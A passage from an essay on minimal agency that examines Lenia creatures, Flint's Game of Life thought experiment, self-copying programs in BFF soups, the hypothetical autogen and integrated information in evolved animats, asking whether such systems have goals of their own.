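4. It improved the design by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The computer works out how a small change in each number would affect the error, and changes all the numbers in the direction that reduces it.
5. It tested the improved design among 20 new sets of obstacles and stored it for later use.

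Each run started from 40 random designs and added 120 more. Hamon and colleagues then tested each design 50 times, for 2,000 steps each time, among 24 obstacles, one of which lay in the creature's path. They called a moving creature a sensorimotor agent if it survived more than 95% of the time. For comparison, they generated designs at random, using the same total number of simulations, about 117,000.

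| | Search with targets | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving creatures | 486 | 30 |
| Those that survived over 95% of the time | 261 | 20 |
| Average speed of the ten best among obstacles | 1.94 | 0.53 |

Nine of the ten runs produced at least one sensorimotor agent, but two runs produced 183 of the 261 agents and two others produced only one each. Twenty of the 30 moving creatures from the random search were robust, a slightly higher share than among those from the guided search. So the guided search was much better at finding creatures that moved, and that moved fast, but a random search can also find robust ones.

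The results in unfamiliar conditions are more impressive. The ten best creatures almost always survived among 48 obstacles, twice as many as before. They still worked when cells updated at random times instead of all together, and when Hamon and colleagues made them much smaller or larger. They tolerated moderate noise, but strong noise or fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. Several creatures in one grid could meet without merging, although the search had only involved one at a time. Some travelled together, separated at an obstacle and then rejoined. In a few cases, two creatures collided just after one had hit a wall, and a third creature formed from the extra matter.

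In one of these tests, Hamon and colleagues deleted part of a creature by hand and it changed direction with no obstacle nearby, so deformation alone is enough to make a creature turn. But nobody has explained a Lenia creature as fully as Beer explained the glider. Beer and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how to extend their method to a continuous world, where an individual no longer consists of a countable list of processes. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) partly addresses this by extending the method to automata with larger neighbourhoods and then to a continuous version of those automata.

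### How much of this was evolution

The search had some features of evolution. It kept a store of designs, copied some of them with random changes, and used the more successful ones as starting points. But it relied mainly on gradient descent, which is closer to design because it calculates which changes will help before making them. When Hamon and colleagues replaced gradient descent with random mutation and kept the best mutant each time, the search did far worse, and most designs vanished or exploded. They note that this version was limited to few simulations. Evolution might have done better with more, particularly since even the random search found 20 robust creatures.

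The search also changed the laws of the world, whereas natural selection changes organisms under fixed laws of physics. This seems to me the larger difference, because much of each creature's design lies in its rule and not in its body. Starting patterns with a lot of noise usually still grew into the same creature, and a large disc of matter broke up into several of them. In effect, the search tuned each rule until it produced one kind of creature.

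How the creatures were found matters little for explanatory reduction. A creature runs on its local rule whether evolution, a gradient or a person chose the rule's numbers, and if it is an agent, it is made of parts that are not agents. The search method does limit what the result shows about origins, since it doesn't show that selection among creatures in a fixed world would produce anything similar. It also limits what we can conclude about goals, because the creatures get past obstacles as a result of Hamon and colleagues scoring designs by how far they got. Creatures from a search without obstacles were faster but much less robust.

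In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) study a version closer to natural evolution. The total amount of matter stays constant, and several species can share one grid and compete for matter. This competition could replace the score used for selection elsewhere, although Hamon and colleagues still leave open-ended evolution without an outside search to future work.

### Could a small pattern steer the whole grid?

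In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) considers a much more ambitious goal for an agent than staying in one piece. In a Game of Life grid of 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ cells, someone chooses the starting state of a corner of 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ cells. The other cells start in random states that this person can't see. Flint asks whether the corner could be chosen so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ generations.

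The corner covers one part in 10²⁰ of the grid's area. It has 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ starting states, while the grid has 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ states, so the corner cannot produce every possible picture. Flint therefore asks only for a rough likeness to a simple picture. He also asks for success with only 99% of the random starts, because some starts make it impossible. For example, if the opposite corner happened to contain the same pattern turned upside down and the rest was empty, the grid would stay symmetrical for ever and could not form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry.

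Flint thinks one plausible answer is to build an AI in the corner. People have built logic gates and whole computers in the Game of Life, and such a computer can calculate anything that a real one can. An AI built this way could gather information, form hypotheses and act on them, although it would have to be far sturdier than existing computers in Life, which stop working if almost any of their "on" cells turns off. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's. An exploding star affects a large region but doesn't control it, because it cannot arrange matter into a chosen shape.

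One advantage of this approach is that it identifies a candidate agent by its influence, without first specifying its boundary, inputs or outputs. The best objection is that the pattern might need very little intelligence. Random cells in Life soon settle into small, scattered patterns, called ash, that stay still or repeat. Ash is much the same everywhere, so if there is a procedure for clearing it, someone could work it out beforehand and build it into a machine that copies itself across the grid, keeps track of its position and puts the right cells in place. The designer might need a great deal of intelligence to find the procedure, but the machine could follow it with very little.

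Whether ash can be cleared is an empirical question that Life enthusiasts have worked on. About a year after Flint's essay, one of them, Dave Greene, reported a lot of progress. He said the technology was not yet proven but might be reliable enough for a very slow builder to produce the smiley face more than 99% of the time. If he is right, the reply probably succeeds for the Game of Life, and the AI hypothesis is false there unless a machine that follows a fixed procedure counts as AI-like.

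Flint could accept that. When a commenter pointed out that trees and bacteria had also reshaped the Earth, he replied that he saw no difference in kind between them, humans and future AIs, and that he had nearly written "life-like" instead. The weaker hypothesis is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that large-scale control requires cognition. Another commenter suggested a harder version, in which the pattern has to discover the rules of its world or regularities in its surroundings. That would be a better test of agency. The ash-clearing machine would fail both this test and Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep following the same procedure even if someone changed the grid's rule so that the procedure no longer worked.

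### Agency or stability

The opposite worry about the Lenia creatures is that they respond to their surroundings but achieve nothing except staying as they are. Many things that are not agents do the same. In the Game of Life, a block is a 2 × 2 square of on cells that never changes, because each cell has three on neighbours and no cell outside has more than two. Gaul analyses the block, like the glider, as a network of processes that maintains itself. He shows a case where nearby cells disturb a block, turning on two extra cells at its edge, and one generation later it is an ordinary block again. If self-maintenance and self-repair were enough for agency, the block would be an agent.

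The block, the glider and the Lenia creature can all cease to exist while the grid continues. Beer and Di Paolo (2023) call this systemic fragility, one of three kinds they distinguish in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*. Because the patterns can cease to exist, they may have a norm in the sense of Barandiaran and colleagues. But a glider does nothing to avoid being destroyed. Its survival depends partly on cells two steps away, which cannot affect it until it is too late. It also needs no energy to persist, whereas Beer points out that a self-producing system in a realistic physics would need a constant supply.

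A Lenia creature does more than the block, since it recovers its shape and also moves off in a new direction. Hamon and colleagues describe the creature as sensing the obstacle through its deformation and then making a collective "decision" about where to grow. That wording may be harmless, but a rubber ball also changes shape when it hits a wall, recovers, and leaves in another direction. Their test for agents checks that the matter stays in one piece and neither vanishes nor spreads. A perfectly stable blob would pass, and also requiring it to move and survive collisions would not exclude the ball.

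The difference, if there is one, is that turning might help the creature survive, whereas the ball would survive anyway. The creatures from the search without obstacles are some evidence for this, since they also moved and held together but were much worse at surviving collisions. Robustness must therefore depend on reactions that the other search fitted to obstacles. We don't know whether turning is one of those reactions or only a side effect of growing back. One could test this by forcing a creature to keep its old direction as it regrows and seeing whether it dies more often.

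*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint, proposes a measure of how far a system determines its own behaviour and gives a small example in the Game of Life. This measure could help compare creatures, but a static block in an empty grid also determines its own behaviour, so a high score might only reflect stability.

On the present evidence, I would call the Lenia creatures very stable individuals with a simple ability to respond, which falls short of agency. They meet the condition of individuality better than the circle catcher or the Avida programs do, because nobody drew their boundaries. But they show no sign of acting to survive except when something is already damaging them, whereas *E. coli* swims towards food before it starves. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food, or obstacles that a creature could survive only by remembering earlier ones. A creature that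 coped with either would be much harder to dismiss as merely stable.

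## Self-copying programs, and whose goals an organism has

The virtual bacteria, Beer's organism and the trail-followers in Avida all evolved towards goals that researchers had chosen. This is a serious objection to any simulation with a fitness function. If an agent's goals must be its own, an organism isn't an agent when the experimenter wrote its apparent goal into the program. Better steering, memory or learning wouldn't make it one, because they only improve its performance on a score that means nothing to it.

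One response is to do without a score. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with random programs, let them interact, and waited to see whether any would start to copy themselves.

### Random programs that began to copy themselves

The programs are written in BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Each program is a string of 64 bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Ten of the 256 values are instructions, zero ends loops, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two "heads" along the string, add 1 to a byte or subtract 1 from it, copy a byte from one head to the other, or repeat a stretch of code. A program's code and its data are the same string, so a program can rewrite itself as it runs.

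The simulation starts with 2¹⁷, or 131,072, random programs, which the researchers call a primordial soup. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs end to end in random pairs and runs each pair as a single program of 128 bytes. It stops a pair that has not finished after reading 8,192 characters, cuts every pair in half again, and returns the halves to the soup. Random mutation also changes a few bytes. The number of programs never changes, and the computer doesn't measure how well any of them does. But a program that writes its own code over its partner leaves two copies where there was one:

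S + F → S + S

Here S is the copier and F, for "food", is whatever program it overwrites.

One copier that appeared in these runs uses a loop of three instructions. The first moves the write head one place to the left, the second copies a byte from the read head to the write head, and the third moves the read head one place to the right. The copy therefore comes out backwards, but it is exact because the program is a palindrome.

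Nobody can look through 131,072 programs by eye, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues needed a number that would change when copiers took over. They defined

high-order entropy = H − K/n

where H is the Shannon entropy of the soup's bytes, which measures how evenly the soup uses the different values, n is the number of bytes, and K is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup. No program can compute K exactly, so they used the size of the soup after a standard compression program had shrunk it. In a random soup, H is 8 bits per byte and compression saves nothing, so the result is about 0. If every program were a copy of one string of 64 different bytes, H would be 6 and the compressed size close to 0, so the result would be nearly 6. A value of at least 1 counted as a takeover.

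The researchers also labelled every byte in one run to trace where it came from. The first copier formed around epoch 2,355, but bytes with the value zero stopped it from working. Zeros then spread through the soup until a new family of copiers took over.

They repeated the experiment 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs in which copiers took over |
|---|---|---|
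| Random, with mutation | About 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed order of pairings | About 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Random, plus one handwritten copier | 128 | 22% |

The last two rows suggest that copiers were rarely present at the start, since a single copier would have had about a one-in-five chance of taking over. The second row shows that mutation wasn't necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly from programs rewriting themselves and each other, not from mutations or a lucky starting set of programs.

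### How much was chance

That conclusion has not held up well. The 2024 measure could detect copiers only after they had taken over, so it could not distinguish when the first copier appeared from when it spread. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same team at Google, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested individual programs directly. They ran each program in front of random bytes, moved the result to the front of new random bytes, and did this five times in several parallel trials. They counted a program as a copier if at least 48 of the 64 bytes kept coming out the same. They then compared the soup with programs generated at random.

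| Where the programs came from | Average number checked before the first copier |
|---|---|
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program apart. Random programs therefore outperformed the soup once someone made instructions common enough. The distribution in the last row still needed only 1.9 million programs when Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at a time, which addresses the possible objection that generating whole programs adds far more randomness than the soup does. With all values equally likely, the same procedure needed 950 million programs, so the result depends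 on making helpful values more common.

They also tested whether copiers have to be built from smaller pieces that programs copied earlier. Cancelling interactions that joined such pieces beyond a set limit slowed the appearance of copiers only a little but stopped them from taking over. Interaction is therefore necessary for copiers to spread but much less important for producing the first one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions an older finding that fits this result, by the computer scientist John Koza, that random search can produce self-copying programs in Lisp.

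If one random program in 29 million is a copier, about one run in 220 will have a copier in its initial soup of 131,072 programs. This figure does not apply exactly to the 2024 runs, because Knierim and colleagues mainly used a slightly different dialect of BFF. The first copier may be a random string that happened to copy itself. That would make the experiment less impressive as a model of life's gradual beginnings, but the copying still wouldn't come from the experimenter's goal, because nobody rewarded the string for copying.

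### What the experimenters still supplied

A simulation without a fitness function can still contain a good deal of design. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter, which reads each byte and carries out the corresponding instruction. The interpreter never wears out, and no program has to build it. The researchers also chose a language with an instruction for copying a byte, split every pair of programs in the middle, and gave each program running time whatever it did.

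The choice of language can decide whether self-copying programs appear at all, and not every soup of programs will eventually produce them. With a version of the language Forth, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. With SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions, although handwritten copiers spread quickly when the researchers added them. The shortest copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, but none appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier either.

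The boundary of each program is less of a problem than it seems, because copiers also appeared when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran versions with one long string and no separate programs. These copiers were stretches of the string. But a stretch doesn't create its own boundary, which is wherever the copying happens to stop.

### A soup with a task

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, reintroduced a score for performing a task, so that rewarded calculation can be compared with unrewarded copying. They used about 524,000 programs of 32 bytes each, written in machine code for the Z80, a real processor. They divided the soup into 32 regions and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was certain to be chosen for an interaction, while one that failed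 had a 30% chance. In some experiments, slow calculation reduced this advantage. The reward did not itself copy a program, whereas in Avida a reward speeds up an organism that already has a copying instruction.

Two kinds of copier dominated in turn. The first used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation. It spread anyway, and programs could solve fewer polynomials. The second used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes, and the programs' ability to calculate then recovered and improved. When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, the second kind still replaced the first, but more slowly.

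So when the researchers' task conflicted with copying, the programs that copied themselves survived. A program that solves its polynomial but can't copy itself is soon overwritten by one that can, while a copier that solves nothing can last for a long time. The goal of calculating polynomials is borrowed from the researchers' score, but copying, if it is a goal at all, doesn't come from any score.

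There are good reasons to doubt that copying itself is enough to give a program a goal. In the Forth soup, a single byte can copy itself to the first position of the other program, so that byte would have a goal too. Barandiaran and colleagues derive an agent's norms from self-maintenance, and copying doesn't maintain the program that does it. A BFF program that does nothing keeps all its bytes unless a mutation changes them or another program overwrites them.

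The copies do maintain the pattern between them, since an intact copy that runs in front of a damaged one will write over the damage. A damaged copy that still works can also spread its damage. But this makes the lineage the thing that persists, and a lineage of scattered programs does not act as one individual. Without a fitness function, the experimenter's goal is gone, but it doesn't follow that the organism has acquired one of its own.

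### The regress behind a goal

Mani Hamidi, a computer scientist, and Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, think that evolution could not supply such a goal by itself. Their paper, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An engineer writes the reward, so the program's standard of success comes from the engineer. This is still true if the program is rewarded for curiosity, because the engineer chose that reward too.

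Animals seem to be in a better position, since their rewards come from the needs of their bodies. Food is rewarding when an animal is short of energy, and warmth when it is cold. On this view, reward comes from bringing the body closer to set points such as its normal temperature. But the set points need explaining too. The usual explanation is that they evolved, because ancestors with unsuitable set points left fewer descendants. Evolution in turn requires units that already persist and copy themselves with variation. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution cannot be the final explanation because it doesn't explain its own preconditions. Evolution is also not an agent, so organisms could not inherit their goals from it.

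*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) makes the same point in terms of physical work. Selection needs more variants than can survive. In living things, producing them takes metabolism, which must already be working against the tendency of organised matter to fall apart.

Hamidi and Deacon also reject the idea that a self-copying molecule such as RNA appeared by chance and started everything off. They say this puts chance in place of a mechanism, and that chance "explains" any outcome equally well. The BFF experiments partly answer this objection. Knierim and colleagues measured how often a self-copying program arises by chance, and found that the rate varied greatly with the mix of bytes. An explanation by chance can therefore yield testable predictions.

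Their other objection is stronger. A molecule carries information only if some system can read it, and the lucky-molecule story leaves that system out. BFF has the same gap, because the researchers supplied the interpreter that reads the programs. The soup shows that selection can start without self-maintaining units in a world where strings last without upkeep and something always reads them, two conditions that chemistry does not provide.

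Still, where a goal came from is a separate question from whose goal it is, and the regress mixes the two. A bacterium's attraction to sugar has an evolutionary history, but the bacterium is what falls apart without sugar. Tracing the attraction to evolution doesn't make the goal any less the bacterium's own, particularly since evolution has no goals. Hamidi and Deacon seem committed to this too. They say that somebody could engineer the kind of system they favour, and they would presumably count its goals as its own. If so, whether a system's goals are its own depends on how it works now, even if someone designed it.

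### A flame and an autogen

Hamidi and Deacon want the regress to end with a system that produces the conditions it needs to persist. A candle flame doesn't qualify. It keeps its shape while matter and energy flow through it, but it burns the wax it depends on, and the better it burns, the sooner it goes out. They call such structures self-eliminating. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe the flame's type of process as terminal, meaning that it runs until outside conditions allow no further change, as a dropped stone falls until it reaches the ground. A process directed at a target stops earlier, at a state set by the system's own organisation.

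Their proposed example is the autogen, a hypothetical structure resembling a virus that needs no host. It combines two terminal processes:

1. Two catalysts, A and B, speed up each other's production from raw materials nearby, so both multiply. Left alone, they would use up the materials and drift apart.
2. The reaction also releases a by-product, molecules that fit together into a closed shell. Left alone, shell growth would stop when it had used up most of the loose molecules.
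3. Because catalysis keeps supplying shell molecules, shells grow best where catalysis is fastest, and so tend to close around some of the catalysts.
4. The closed shell cuts off the raw materials. The reaction stops, with the catalysts still together.
5. If something breaks the shell where there are raw materials, catalysis restarts and builds a new shell. If the contents scatter widely enough, more than one autogen may form.

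Each process supplies what the other needs and also stops it from running to its end. When an autogen closes, it keeps the conditions for starting again inside it, unlike a flame, which stops once the conditions for burning are gone. It can also succeed or fail at persisting, whatever an observer thinks, which gives it a norm in the sense of Barandiaran and colleagues. Hamidi and Deacon consider it the smallest system that acts on its own behalf. They add that heredity could begin here, with the arrangement passing from one autogen to the next before any molecule such as DNA recorded it, in which case the system that reads the information would be older than the information.

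Hamidi and Deacon compare the autogen with Thermina, a minimal model of an autonomous agent that Aguilera and Barandiaran published in 2024. Thermina is based on the physics of small, fluctuating systems far from equilibrium. Like the autogen, it has a circular organisation in which using energy helps to keep the system going. Hamidi and Deacon object that Thermina's designers built this circularity in. They say the set-up includes an outside "charger" whose geometry guarantees that the energy does something useful.

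This criticism is fair about maintenance. If an autogen's shell breaks, its own chemistry can replace it, whereas on their description nothing inside Thermina produces the constraint that makes its use of energy productive. The criticism is much weaker about origins. The autogen needs two catalysts that make each other and also happen to release a molecule that forms shells. Deacon and García-Valdecasas observe that processes of both kinds are common in living things, but that doesn't explain how the right pair would have met before life existed. The first autogen may also have needed a lucky accident, though perhaps a smaller one than the first RNA did.

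Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how an autogenic process would start Darwinian selection in a brain, one of the places where they hope to apply the idea. They also say that their minimal agency is necessary but not sufficient for human agency, and that their account doesn't deal with the step to multicellular organisms or to animals with nervous systems.

### Whether the autogen supports reduction

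Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that their model does not reduce goal-directedness to selection, chemistry or chance. Yet every step in the list above is ordinary chemistry, and none of the molecules has a goal. The list adds only the arrangement of the reactions, which is part of the mechanism. If the autogen works as they describe and is an agent, their model is an explanatory reduction of agency.

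Their denial makes sense as a rejection of narrower claims. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since the first autogen would have had no selected ancestors. Goal-directedness also can't be identical with these particular molecules, because other materials could have the same organisation. But explanatory reduction allows for this kind of multiple realisation, in which different materials have the same organisation.

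Froese, Karelin and Ikegami make a more radical criticism in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*. They propose a "participation criterion", under which behaviour directed at an end must differ measurably from behaviour that isn't, in a way that physiology doesn't already explain. They argue that the autogen fails this criterion because its chemistry specifies everything it does, so calling it goal-directed changes nothing.

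The first half of the criterion is reasonable, and the autogen can probably meet it. *Exploring Constraint* describes a computer simulation that compares the two processes with and without coupling, and reports that coupling adds a constraint. Froese and colleagues would answer that the constraint produces the effect and the end is superfluous. But this is Kim's exclusion argument again, and it assumes that an end must be something beyond the organisation that brings it about. By that standard, no fully explained system could have goals, so the criterion rules out explanatory reduction in advance without finding a fault in it.

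They propose that goals show up in the body as changes that physiology alone can't fully predict. They admit that applying this to thermodynamics is speculative. The proposal also has an awkward consequence: no simulated organism could pass this test, however it behaved, because nothing in a simulation run is unpredictable in this sense.

Another criticism from Froese and colleagues seems to me more damaging. The autogen tends towards complete inactivity and stays inactive until something outside breaks it open. Deacon kept the model simple by leaving out any ability to initiate behaviour. But Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be a source of activity, and a closed autogen does nothing to find raw materials or avoid damage. *E. coli*, by contrast, changes how it swims while still intact. The case that the autogen has a norm of its own is stronger than the case that it is an agent.

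### Whether a simulated autogen would have its own goals

The simulation in *Exploring Constraint* raises the question directly, because a programmer decides which simulated molecules speed up which reactions. In a real autogen, the laws of chemistry determine this, and nobody thinks they give the autogen its goals. It matters more whether the program scores a closed shell as a success. Even without a score, if the shell fails to re-form, the catalysts drift apart and the structure is lost, whereas Beer's organism could miss every circle without losing any connections.

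So if a simulated autogen had a goal, I think the goal would be its own, but I'm less certain that it would have one. Hamidi and Deacon tie agency to the second law of thermodynamics, and a computer uses electricity in much the same way whether its simulated molecules hold together or scatter. They would probably say that the simulated structure has nothing at risk, but that depends on whether an agent needs a real metabolism. Even someone who thinks it doesn't should expect little agency from a simulated autogen, because it would be as passive as the chemical one.

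A more promising simulation would combine the soup's activity with the autogen's dependence on itself. *Computational Life* describes an early program soup, Coreworld, in which each operation used energy from a local supply. A new simulation could also make a program's bytes decay unless the program used energy to repair them, and scatter the energy so that the program had to search for it. A program that stopped searching would then fall apart without an experimenter having to give it a lower score.

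## Evolved networks whose causal structure has been measured

Claims that agency is irreducible, like the one Deacon and García-Valdecasas make for the autogen, are hard to assess without an exact definition of "irreducible". The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues define irreducibility as a quantity, and they have calculated it for simulated creatures that evolved to catch falling blocks.

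Researchers call these creatures animats. An animat's controller, a Markov Brain, is a small network of elements that are each on or off. At every time step, a rule sets each element according to which elements were on one step earlier. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved animats with two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements. Their rules involved no chance. The motors don't affect the other elements, so the two sensors and four hidden elements determine what happens next. These six elements have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a table of 64 rows describes everything the network can do.

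The task is a variant of the one Beer gave his circle catcher. The world is 16 units wide and 36 high, and a block that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The animat sits on the bottom row and is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a gap between them. Each step, a block falls one unit and drifts one unit left or right. A sensor turns on when any part of the block is directly above it, at whatever height. The animat has to overlap with blocks of some sizes when they land and avoid blocks of other sizes.

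Each animat inherited a list of numbers that encoded its connections and rules. The first generation had no connections. The program tested 100 animats per generation on 128 trials each, and every success made an animat 2% more likely to be copied. Albantakis and colleagues ran evolution 50 times on each of four tasks, with 60,000 generations per run.

| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average final score | Runs with a perfect score |
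|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 1, briefly |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | None (best 97.7%) |

The tasks differ in how much an animat has to remember. In task 1, only the larger block can cover both sensors at once, so the animat can tell the sizes apart from what it senses at a single moment, but it still needs memory to work out which way a block is drifting. In task 2, neither block can cover both sensors, and the animat has to combine what it senses at different moments. In task 4, every block can cover both sensors, and telling the sizes apart takes a memory of at least three steps.

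### What integrated information measures

Tononi developed integrated information theory as a theory of consciousness, but researchers can use its measures without accepting that it explains consciousness. The measures quantify how much a set of elements as a whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately.

The best animat from task 4 had three hidden elements, A, B and C. Suppose A is on and B is off. If we know only that B is off, C has a 75% chance of being on at the next step. If we know only that A is on, B is certain to be on at the next step. If we know both facts, B and C are both certain to be on. The pair therefore carries information about the next step that A and B do not carry separately. To count as a mechanism in its own right, a pair must also carry such information about the previous step. In the state the researchers analysed, A and B together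 do not meet this requirement, but A with C and B with C do.

To test whether a whole system is reducible to its parts, a researcher divides its elements into two groups and replaces the signals from one group to the other with random noise, leaving the signals in the opposite direction intact. The researcher compares the system's causal structure before and after this cut, repeats the process for every possible division, and finds the cut that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is the integrated information, Φ (phi). If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system counts as reducible.

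This is why a system without feedback between its elements always counts as reducible, whatever it does. Suppose an animat has to remember a signal until the end of a trial. Two elements that copy each other can pass the signal back and forth, with the motor responding whenever either is on. Noise in either direction would destroy the memory, so Φ is above zero. But a trial lasts only 36 steps, so a chain of 36 elements could make the animat move in exactly the same way. The signal would move one place along the chain at each step, and the motor would respond whenever any element was on. Later elements in the chain send nothing back to earlier ones, so there are no signals to cut in that direction, and Φ is zero.

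An element that sends its state back to itself can also store a signal without raising Φ, because a single element cannot be divided. Φ therefore measures one aspect of how a network produces its behaviour, not its memory or skill, and two networks with identical behaviour can have different values.

### Harder tasks and more integrated networks

The results from the evolved animats support this. Of the 13 that ended with a perfect score on task 1, seven had a Φ of zero and six had a Φ above zero. Of the 22 with a perfect score on task 2, six had a Φ of zero and 16 had a Φ above zero. On task 4, the best score without integration was 89.8%, and all eight animats that scored above 90% had integrated networks. Albantakis and colleagues also tracked Φ and the score along each line of descent. The correlation between the two averaged 0.11 on task 1 and 0.50 on task 4 (1 would mean that they always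 rose and fell together).

The researchers repeated task 1 with one sensor disabled, to separate the effect of more complicated surroundings on Φ from that of the need for memory. The blocks were the same, but an animat could no longer tell a block's size from its sensors at a single moment. The average score fell to 82.8%, and the networks evolved to be more integrated than those with two working sensors. Disabling a motor also led to more integration. The demands of a task therefore depend on the animat's body as well as its environment.

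Integration is an advantage when a network has at most four hidden elements, because feedback lets it do more with each one. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of these tasks if it had enough elements and time, as the chain of 36 does. Their results are therefore about which design evolution tends to find when elements are scarce, and don't show that reducible networks lack some ability.

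They also provide many examples of multiple realisation, whereas Beer analysed only one organism. Among the animats that scored perfectly on task 1 at any point, the integrated ones had 341 different transition tables and 332 patterns of behaviour, built on 15 wiring diagrams. The others had 60 tables, 44 patterns of behaviour and 11 wiring diagrams. A detailed explanation of one perfect animat would therefore apply to few of the rest.

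A complete table, like a complete trace of an Avida program, is not yet an explanation. Albantakis and colleagues interpret only some of the rows. In the best task 4 animat, for example, when A and C are on while the right sensor is on, the network returns to the same state at the next step, and that state switches on the right motor. They suggest that the pair means "keep going right". This explains, without reference to a goal, how the animat follows a block. They did not explain in this way how it distinguishes a block of five units from one of six, but nothing suggests that that would require more than the table and the movement of the blocks.

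### What caused the animat to move left

Albantakis and Tononi think such an explanation would still leave something out. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the best task 4 animat in finer detail. They replaced each of its three hidden elements and two motors with a "black box" of 10 to 17 simple logic gates, such as AND gates, which turn on only if all their inputs are on. Including the two sensors, the rebuilt animat had 72 parts. Four steps inside the boxes corresponded to one step of the original network, and each box passed on only the state of its output gate. The rebuilt animat behaved exactly like the original.

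They then calculated Φ for the 43 gates in the three hidden boxes, and again for the three boxes treated as single elements. Φ was 0.032 for the gates and higher for the boxes. The weakest cut severed one connection between two gates. It affected only those two gates, but when the boxes were treated as single elements, it changed several relations between A, B and C. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, had already found that such grouping can raise Φ. Since 43 gates have almost nine trillion possible states, nobody could check every set of gates or every way of grouping them, and another grouping may have an even higher Φ.

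The researchers also looked for the cause of one action, moving left, which the animat does when its left motor is on and its right motor is off. At the level of gates, the left motor's output gate turned on because both its inputs had been on, and the right motor's stayed off because one of its inputs had been off. These two causes share no inputs. Each accounts for the state of one motor, but neither accounts for the two states occurring together. At the level of boxes, the combination had its own cause, which was that the first sensor and A had been off while C had been on. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that someone who knows all the gates can predict that the animat will move left but has no causal explanation for the move.

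This conclusion seems too strong. The search among the gates went back one small step at a time, whereas a step between boxes lasts four small steps. Since the state of a box is the state of its output gate, the cause the researchers found consists of one sensor and two gates, four small steps earlier. Someone who had never heard of the boxes could trace both motor signals back that far and find that both depended on the same gate, the output of A. When the researchers traced the causes back gate by gate, the output gates of the boxes stood out as bottlenecks through which most of the influence passed. Picking out those gates and that interval does already describe the animat coarsely, but the coarse description is then a useful selection of facts about gates.

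Φ might contribute more to the definition of an agent, because it could identify the observer-independent boundary that Barandiaran and colleagues require. According to integrated information theory, a system's boundary encloses the set of elements with the highest Φ. In the animat, this set appears to be A, B and C. The sensors and motors fall outside it because they are connected to the rest in only one direction, so the theory treats them as part of the animat's surroundings. The seven perfect animats with a Φ of zero have no such boundary, even though they catch and avoid the same blocks as the other six. Φ has no bearing on whose goal an animat pursues, because the goal comes from the fitness function whether or not its Φ is zero.

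### Four states and two

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Erik Hoel (2016), who worked with Albantakis and Tononi, argues more generally that a coarse description can contain more information about causes than the detailed description it is derived from. He opposes the view that all the information is in the details and that coarse descriptions are useful only because detailed ones are too long to work with. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this view the "null hypothesis" of reductionism.

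He measures this with effective information. Imagine setting a system to each of its n states in turn, equally often, and recording what it does next. Effective information is

EI = (1/n) · Σ_i D(next state after state i ‖ next state on average)

where D measures, in bits, how much the outcome of setting state i differs from the average outcome over all the states. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p · log₂(p/q). EI is high if each state leads reliably to a different result. It is zero if the choice of state makes no difference to what follows.

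In an example system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each, while state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter puts the system in each state equally often, each state also has a probability of one quarter of coming next.

| State set by the experimenter | What follows | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/3 each | log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) = 0.415 bits |
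| 4 | 4, with certainty | log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits |

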